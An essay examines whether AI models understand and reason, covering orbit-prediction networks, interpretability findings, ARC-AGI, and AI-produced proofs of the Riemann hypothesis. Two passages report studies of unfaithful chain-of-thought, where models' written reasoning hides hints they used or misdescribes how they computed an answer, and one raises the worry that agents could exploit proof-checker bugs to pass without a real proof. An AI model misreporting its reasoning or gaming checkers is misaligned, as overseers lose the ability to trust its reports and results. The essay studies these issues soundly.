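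They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

so the force grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them, they found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

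That comparison favours the simple method, because the network had to infer the relevant quantities from positions. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so positions alone don't reveal it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two of the correct forces from each test system, so the network only had to infer how force changes with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the network's predictions didn't fit Newton's law.

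A better objection is that the network didn't need the law of gravity to predict the planets' paths. The simulated planets didn't attract each other, so Kepler's rules were enough. Kepler understood something about orbits without knowing Newton's law, and perhaps the network did too. The Princeton framework is useful here because it separates understanding orbits from understanding gravity. The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't understand gravity, but it provides much less evidence about whether the network understood orbits.

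It also provides little evidence about large language models, which can recite Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most results were poor. A physicist might well have tried an inverse-square law, but asking a model to write out hundreds of numbers is an awkward way to test whether it has thought of one.

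### What researchers find inside models

Research on the board game Othello gives a more favourable picture. Players take turns placing discs, and one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules, and it learned to make legal moves. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, researchers could read the state of every square from the network's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

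Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about similar networks. Given only 100 examples of a new task that depended on the board, the networks didn't generalize as though they were tracking it. When they reconstructed the board, they often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged, so they seemed to have learned just enough of the board to find those moves. But a further test showed that a transformer trained on Othello had learned something about the board that it could use for another purpose. It learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the same network without that training.

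Beckmann and Queloz treat the internal board as one of three levels of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding: the model connects different appearances of the same thing. A feature (a pattern of internal activity) in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model said that it was the bridge.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects things into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
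- Principled understanding: the model replaces many memorized facts with a rule that covers them all.

Their example of the third level is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock-style addition. It added modulo 113, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 112. It memorized its examples first and only much later got new sums right, by representing numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

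Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

summed over five values of k. Take 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 modulo 113. When c is 13, every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as it can be. With a small k, 12 and 14 score almost as high. Larger values of k separate neighbouring numbers better but give high scores to some distant ones, and only 13 does well on all five.

That network could do nothing else, but researchers have found comparable structures in general-purpose models. Queloz and Beckmann describe a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that handles ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. To work out "eight months after June", the model adds 8 and 6, and later converts 14 into February. They also discuss how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia,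 a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, another symptom of the condition. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted an alternative diagnosis.

These findings refute the claim that language models contain only associations between words. They don't show how often models use the better mechanisms. Researchers managed to decipher each case, usually in a small or older model, with tools that give only approximate results. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may have been enough.

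### Whether patchy understanding is a lack of understanding

Both kinds of evidence point to a mixture of good mechanisms and shortcuts. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this "fractured understanding", a patchwork of overlapping structures, each reliable in its own area. The paper counts it as real but partial understanding and points out that people often have something similar, as when they catch balls or learn languages without deriving what they do from a few general principles.

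Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured", because it suggests that something whole has broken. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. No juror grasps the whole case, but the jury can still reach a sound verdict. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of about 92 from one pathway with a last digit of 5 from another to get 95. On this view, a model understands something if it has sound mechanisms for it that operate when needed and determine its answer. GPT-4o's failed rhyme may have failed only the last condition, since the model could detect that the word didn't rhyme but wrote it anyway.

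A shortcut can work on every familiar case and then fail without warning on a new one. The argument for calling patchiness a deficiency is that people can notice when a shortcut is failing and look for a more general principle. Beckmann and Queloz made this argument themselves in the earlier paper, and concluded that the mixture of mechanisms in language models gives us less reason to trust them.

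I don't think the number of mechanisms a system uses determines whether it understands something. Two pathways that together produce the right sum leave nothing out. But understanding how the parts of a subject fit together includes giving compatible answers to related questions. By that standard, the orbit network, with its five incompatible laws, did not understand gravity, and GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme was at best partial. People often fall short of this standard too. For example, many who ride a bicycle every day can't draw one that would steer.

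Patchy understanding is therefore deficient where the patches conflict or leave gaps, and is otherwise a different way of organizing understanding. Models and people also have gaps in different places. A teacher can usually assume that a student who defines a haiku correctly will recognize one, but anyone testing a model has to check both abilities.

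## Reasoning, and whether it requires understanding

Reasoning means moving from premises or evidence to a conclusion through steps that support it. The word covers both the process of working something out and the result, such as an argument on paper. For example, a student who copies a friend's good proof hands in the result without having gone through the process.

Three standards for judging an inference are easy to confuse. An inference is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. A program that prints random sentences could print a valid argument by chance. An inference is reliable if the method behind it usually leads to true conclusions. A doctor who diagnoses chickenpox from a rash may nearly always be right, though the inference isn't valid because other illnesses cause similar rashes. The third standard is whether someone draws the conclusion because of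 the evidence that supports it. A juror who hears conclusive fingerprint evidence but convicts because she dislikes the defendant's face doesn't meet this standard, even though the evidence supports her verdict.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Lewis Carroll raised a difficulty for views like this in 1895. If drawing a conclusion requires the further belief that the premises support it, that belief looks like another premise, and using it would require yet another belief. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without a further belief. We can avoid the regress by requiring only that the reasoner wouldn't have drawn the conclusion if the premises hadn't supported it. Experimenters can test this on people and machines by changing a premise.

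*Bhatt Conjectures* (Bhatt, 2025) proposes a stricter behavioural definition, under which a system reasons about a class of problems only if it can solve them in any logically equivalent form, including forms unlike anything in its training. Ananya describes a test of this kind, in which GPT-4 was far better at sums like 27 + 62 in base 10 than in base 9, where the answer is 100. But people wouldn't meet Bhatt's definition either. In Peter Wason's card experiments, most people couldn't work out how to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, though later experimenters found that most could when a rule of the same form was about under-age drinking. So it seems better to treat independence from wording as a matter of degree.

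### Why the written steps may not be the real ones

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. When it writes out intermediate steps, they become part of its input, so it can use them much as a person uses scratch paper. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this well by having them attempt many problems with checkable answers, then making the chains of steps that ended in a right answer more probable. Since the reward usually depends on the answer, training can reinforce written steps that don't describe the computation that produced it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it does describe that computation.

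Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a simple example of unfaithful reasoning. It adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, but when Anthropic's researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by another Anthropic team, tested models by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

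Despite these results, written steps may sometimes affect a model's answer. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way, so its answers to hard problems probably depend more on the text. Researchers can check by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes. People's explanations are often unfaithful as well. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then praised the quality of the pair they had chosen. The shoppers could still reason. Unfaithful steps are a reason to doubt a model's account of its reasoning, but the model may still have reasoned in some other way.

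### Whether reasoning and understanding come apart

A calculator follows valid steps without understanding what its numbers represent. If following rules to a correct conclusion counts as reasoning, then a calculator reasons, and reasoning does not require understanding. But most people would say that a calculator only calculates, and would reserve "reasoning" for something that also decides which calculation to do. In that case, the example shows only that the word "reasoning" has a broad sense and a narrow one.

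A proof checker such as Lean is a harder case. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if the rules allow it. Unless it has a bug, the kernel never accepts an unsupported conclusion, so it meets the weaker version of Boghossian's requirement better than any person does. But it only checks the steps and doesn't choose them.

A program can, at least in principle, choose steps and find proofs without understanding the subject. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that within a fixed formal system, an algorithm can eventually prove any provable statement by going through all possible proofs. This search is hopeless in practice because, with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings only 100 symbols long, and interesting proofs are far longer. Anything that finds long proofs in a reasonable time has to ignore nearly all the possible steps.

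The best argument that good reasoning on open problems requires understanding is that the rules allow an enormous number of steps that lead nowhere, and mathematicians use their understanding of the subject to pick the few worth trying. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make the historical version of this point in *After Math*, writing that until recently no mathematician could have produced an enormously complicated formal proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

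Choosing good steps doesn't always require understanding. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, chose excellent moves by searching millions of positions and scoring them with a fairly simple formula. The case for understanding is stronger when a system picks useful steps in many branches of mathematics and combines them. To do that, it must somehow track which facts bear on which others, and on an ability-based account that is a large part of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience can still deny that the system understands, but that disagreement is about what the word means.

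Understanding also seems to occur without reasoning. When 16 dots are arranged in a square and divided into L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots, many people see at once that adding successive odd numbers always gives a square, without going through any steps they could report. If reasoning means conscious stepwise inference, they have understood without reasoning. But if someone claimed to see this and couldn't say how many dots the next layer would add, we would doubt that she had understood, and answering that question takes a small inference. So an insight can come without reasoning, but it's hard to see how someone could understand a subject without being able to reason about it at all.

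Insight also needs checking. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so dominant in mathematics because no other way of checking intuitions worked on a large scale. De Toffoli and Duede give the example of William Thurston, who had a major insight into the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. The mathematicians Jaffe and Quinn complained that his proofs were too incomplete and could hold up others' work, but nobody doubts that he understood the subject.

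### *The Illusion of Thinking*

If a model reasons, making a puzzle longer without changing its logic shouldn't suddenly defeat it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles that they could enlarge at will, and a simulator checked every move:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
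- Checker Jumping: swap two sets of pieces on a line by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of people over a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The reasoning models of early 2025 solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also started to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Bhatt treats the collapse as a failure of reasoning because the puzzles kept the same logical structure as they grew.

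Critics replied that some of the failures came from the experiment's design rather than from poor reasoning. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The Apple researchers required models to write out every move within 64,000 tokens, which was too few for the largest towers. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the best-known reply, noticed that the models' outputs sometimes included a note that the list was being cut short. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, the models wrote correct ones. He also pointed out that the researchers had marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

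Small errors also add up over many moves. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, reports a version of this argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving five discs is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. For ten discs, it is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about 0.003%. The model's scores would collapse as discs were added, even though its reasoning had not changed.

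These replies explain much of the result but not all of it. The models also failed at ten discs, although that solution fits well within 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disc tower, yet it went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in eleven moves, so neither length nor impossibility explains the failure. The Apple researchers suggested that such River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few examples. Lawsen's programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the Tower of Hanoi program is in many textbooks. The models of early 2025 could evidently reason to some extent, but their success depended heavily on how familiar the puzzle was.

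Progress on such puzzles has been fast. The 2024 essay originally reported that language models did badly at Blocks World, and that disguising the puzzle with strange words reduced their success to almost nothing. A later update to the essay reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and calls this significant evidence for general reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how a team at the company Cognizant solved a Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each move to separate copies of a small model and letting them vote. Because the team supplied the strategy, the result shows that a system can carry out a long procedure reliably, but it is little evidence of whether the system could discover one. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of discovery, because those games come without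 instructions.

### The proofs of late 2026

Open problems are a harder test of discovery. One involved 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. The problem was whether the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis held. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI proof that it need not. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a machine-checked version in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input.

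The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, the hypothesis says that every zero of the function has real part ½. The positions of the zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In October, OpenAI's AI proved the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which keeps the real parts of the zeros below some fixed number less than 1. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and a generalization of it, which he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper.

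The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified that the statement in Lean's mathematical library correctly expresses the hypothesis, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Using several checkers matters because any one of them could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this unasked, but wrote a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard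 axioms.

### What a machine check establishes about reasoning

The checks establish that every step in the finished proof is valid. GPT-4 sometimes got a multiplication right through wrong steps, but a Lean proof can't be right that way because the checkers examine every step. A valid proof of this length can't be found by luck, so the process that produced it must have been very good at choosing steps.

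Checking a proof doesn't reveal who chose the steps or how. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but the less famous 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

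A check also doesn't cover any explanation in ordinary language that comes with the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the two don't correspond. A reader who studied only the written version could get the wrong idea of why the theorem is true. Similarly, a model's written chain of reasoning can be plausible and accompany a correct answer without being how the model got it.

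### What mathematicians say about the ideas

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came with a readable proof. A new Navier–Stokes result had a clear general strategy but still needed a properly written paper, and the Riemann proof was the least digested of the three.

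Number theorists had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the AI instead found hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Seeing that ideas from different places fit together is close to what people ordinarily mean by understanding, and the specialists who knew these ideas best hadn't seen it, although one can read the lack of a new concept as a limitation.

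People know the outline of the full Riemann proof but not yet the reason its hardest part works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, which holds throughout long stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would push the sums above that bound somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
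3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is ½. A zero to the left would have a mirror image to the right, so all of them lie on the line.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The first is the difficult one, and it draws on several deep theories. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

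### Whose understanding is missing

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that such a result is only half a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They think a proof justifies belief partly by being intelligible, because a person can in principle go through it without trusting anyone else. Yates (2026), by contrast, expects in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

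The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because De Toffoli and Duede describe what mathematicians have gained, while Yates describes what the AI can do. Buzzard's "we" also refers to people. That mathematicians don't yet understand the proof doesn't show that Claude doesn't, just as a student's confusion doesn't show that the lecturer is confused. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* contrasts Niels Abel's original proof about solving equations, which is now almost forgotten, with Évariste Galois's more general framework, which transformed algebra. Galois's work gave later mathematicians far more insight, but nobody infers from this that Abel didn't understand equations.

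Still, people usually test understanding by asking for an explanation. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao writes that current AI tools have a decidedly mixed record at explaining proofs, though he expects them to improve considerably. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that anyone who proves a theorem should at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already known, and criticizes OpenAI's October papers for failing to credit ideas properly. That failing in the published papers doesn't show that the model couldn't have separated the new steps from the known ones if someone had asked.

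The length of the Riemann proof also looked like a sign of poor understanding. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke, put the figure at about 60,000, and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. He was apparently right, since five days after the release Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems. Shortening a proof that much normally requires some understanding of which parts are necessary, although people took part and some of the cuts may have been mechanical.

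Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, makes a more deflationary comparison, to Deep Blue's brute-force search. He adds that he isn't a mathematician and that he generated his analysis automatically. Claude probably tried many steps, but blind search couldn't have found even the short version of the proof. The comparison therefore holds only if something as simple as Deep Blue's scoring formula guided the search, and there is no evidence of that.

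Models seem to choose steps differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. Proofs from different AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and the gap was more likely to appear for more complex propositions. A model that proves a theorem differently can understand it just as well, but the difference makes it riskier to assume that the model also knows what a human who proved it would know. A better test would be to drop one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model, without letting it run Lean, which steps would fail and whether another route would repair them. A system that had only searched until the checker accepted a proof should do badly on this test.

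### What follows for general intelligence

If reasoning doesn't require understanding, even on open problems, then the proofs show that AI systems can reason extremely well in mathematics, but someone who claims that they have general intelligence needs separate evidence that they understand anything. In that case, we should also expect the systems to do best where a checker can reject bad steps, and much worse where nobody can quickly tell whether a step was good, as with the evaluations they designed for METR.

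If choosing good steps on open problems does require understanding, as seems more likely, then the proofs are evidence of both reasoning and understanding. But they are evidence of understanding only in number theory and the theory of computation, and a great mathematician may be hopeless at running a shop. This conclusion answers one objection to the claim of general intelligence, that the systems merely manipulate symbols, but it doesn't settle how broad their intelligence is.

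A critic can also hold that the models don't reason at all, because real inference requires a conscious grasp that the premises support the conclusion. If general intelligence requires reasoning, then on this view no proof they produce could count in favour of their having it. Definitions based on economic value or on achieving goals wouldn't be affected, since they don't mention reasoning. The position is consistent, but it makes "reasoning" much less useful for predicting what a system can do. Someone who relied on the critic's sense of the word in October would have had no reason to expect the Riemann hypothesis to be settled in November, and would have no better idea now which problem might be next.

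## Having skills and being able to acquire them

The proofs of late 2026 show that AI systems have great skill in mathematics, but not how much practice that skill took or how quickly the same systems would pick up an unrelated one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much of it as they like by supplying data or built-in knowledge. For example, they can have a program practise on millions of games or write an expert's rules into it. The program may then play superbly and still be unable to learn anything else.

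Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, probably using abilities that would have helped in other subjects too. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers, as the puns of Block's machine did. Chollet thinks that people who accuse critics of changing the standard for intelligence after each AI success overlook this difference, and mistake the product of intelligence for the process that made it.

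### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skill. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

For any solvable task there is a shortest program that solves it well enough, and the length of that program in bits measures how much there is to know. The terms are:

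- θ (skill): the score that counts as solving the task. ω is the value that the people setting the test place on reaching it.
- C (curriculum): one possible course of lessons and feedback that brings the system to that score. p(C) is its probability, so a system that succeeds only sometimes gets a lower total.
- GD (generalisation difficulty): the share of the solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles every training case perfectly.
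- P (priors): the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- E (experience): the relevant new information that the lessons offer, as a proportion of the solution's length. If the system fails to absorb a lesson and has to repeat it, the lesson counts again.

Chollet describes generalization difficulty (GD) in words as the share that training explains, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which is the quantity the definition requires. In his example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

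Take a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start with 200 of those bits. One pass through the lessons offers another 400, and each system has to work out the last 400 for itself, so P is 0.2 and GD is 0.4 for both. A absorbs the lessons the first time, which makes its E 0.4. B absorbs nothing until the fourth pass, so its E is 4 × 0.4, or 1.6. They finish with the same skill. With ω, θ and p(C) all set to 1, their scores are

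A: 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

B: 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.22

They would get the same score on an exam at the end, but by Chollet's measure A is three times as intelligent. A system with the whole solution built in would have a GD of 0, so its intelligence score would also be 0, however well it performed.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to fair comparison. Chollet recommends comparing systems on tasks that all of them can learn, at a fixed level of skill and with similar starting knowledge. He leaves computing power, time and energy out of his definition, though he thinks others could reasonably add them, and he doesn't present it as the only valid one.

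### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists make a similar distinction, which comes from Raymond Cattell. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that learned knowledge doesn't help with. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill that a person has built up. Psychologists test fluid intelligence with tasks such as puzzles about abstract patterns, and crystallised intelligence with tasks such as vocabulary questions. As people age, their scores on the puzzles usually start to fall decades before their vocabulary scores do.

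Chollet matches skill with crystallised intelligence and the ability to acquire skill with fluid intelligence. The second match is less close than it seems, because the pattern puzzles used to measure fluid intelligence test reasoning about something new more directly than they test learning. A puzzle takes a few minutes, and the person who solves it needn't remember anything from it the next day.

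A large vocabulary is decent indirect evidence that a person learns well, because most people hear a lot of words and some pick up many more than others. The same inference doesn't work for a language model, because it is trained on far more text than any person encounters. That is one way to read the psychologists Ilić and Gignac's question about whether language models' test scores show achievement rather than intelligence.

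### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one task, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solving the tasks requires no language, only knowledge that Chollet takes to be more or less innate: that objects persist, that agents have goals, how to count, and simple geometry.

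ARC-AGI-2 kept this format and made the rules harder. ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March. It replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, and players have to carry what they learn into harder levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence and the third as a test of adapting on the fly. The AI scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and most of the human scores come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the 2025 contest.

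| Version | Human results | Best AI result by November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 and several others) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People solved every game | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

Between two and ten people tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, and the designers kept the tasks that at least two of them had solved. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves every task, and GPT-6.2 may well do better than most individuals.

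Costs vary widely. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which strictly limited computing power, solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 each. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of Astra's whole run at about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the one that preserved its reasoning. People were cheaper. They received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. At those rates, $19,000 would pay for more than 1,000 finished games, and the benchmark contains only hundreds. Counting only the electricity a person's brain uses, instead of their time, an attempt costs less than a tenth of a cent.

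### What the falls of the tests showed

High scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI showed that models can work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. The tasks were unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. But the format has been public since 2019, and developers can train a model on any number of similar puzzles. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and a format that stays the same for years can't fully meet that condition.

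The scores also didn't show that a model could explore. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the test conditions. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. When the harness kept that reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human players could remember their reasoning between moves, so this looks like an auxiliary factor. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the test. Still, a real gap seems to remain for weaker models. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

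Astra then beat ARC-AGI-3 itself within months of the benchmark's launch in March, when the best models scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) still put the record at 30.2% in late July, six weeks before Astra. ARC Prize had expected even a model that finished the games to need many more actions than people, but Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median for people who completed the level. Astra also wrote something like a theory of each game in its notes, describing the objects, controls and rules in a shorthand it had made up, and used it to plan its moves.

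This is strong evidence of efficient learning, but it bears only on E, the experience term in Chollet's formula. Astra's prior knowledge, P, is unknown. It began with whatever its training had taught it about video games, and the people had their own experience of games, so nobody knows whether they started with equal knowledge. Counting actions also favours a system that can compute for a long time between moves.

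However, practice on some games of this kind doesn't automatically carry over to others. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote harnesses to do better on some ARC-AGI-3 games. On games they hadn't worked on, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4, so there may have been no gain. The experiment tested changes to the harness, and training the model itself might transfer better.

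The games also have fixed rules and goals, which most jobs don't. In the same month that GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models that fell short on Epoch AI's own work.

### Whether a slow learner is any less a master

Chen and colleagues reject efficiency as a requirement, arguing that a slow learner can master a skill as fully as a fast one. A patient has no reason to care whether her surgeon trained for six years or twelve. Language models have very low sample efficiency during training, meaning that they need a lot of material to reach a given level of skill. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion tokens. But developers need to train a model only once, and millions of people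 can then use it.

The reply is right about mastery of a known skill but less convincing about general intelligence, which has to extend to tasks that nobody prepared the system for. If a new disease appears, the surgeon who learns from ten cases is more useful than the one who needs ten thousand, because ten thousand cases may not exist. Slow learning is a serious limitation wherever experience is scarce, expensive or dangerous.

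That argument concerns how efficiently a system learns now, and a model whose training was very inefficient may still learn quickly afterwards. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, but we don't count those years when we judge how fast a child learns. Chollet's own account allows this comparison. He wants to correct for built-in knowledge of objects, numbers and so on, but not for built-in ways of learning, because those "*are* intelligence". So he should count Astra's training against it if the training gave it knowledge of similar games, but not if it mainly gave it better ways to learn. He admits that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective, and nobody has found a good way to draw it for a language model.

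The choice of starting point can change the result by a large factor. If we treat the trained model as the system, its training enters the formula as P, which can never exceed 1, and knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts. If we treat the untrained network as the system, training counts as experience, E, which has no upper limit. Bach is treating the untrained network as the system when he complains that an intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Someone deciding whether to give a model an unfamiliar job should treat the trained model as the system.

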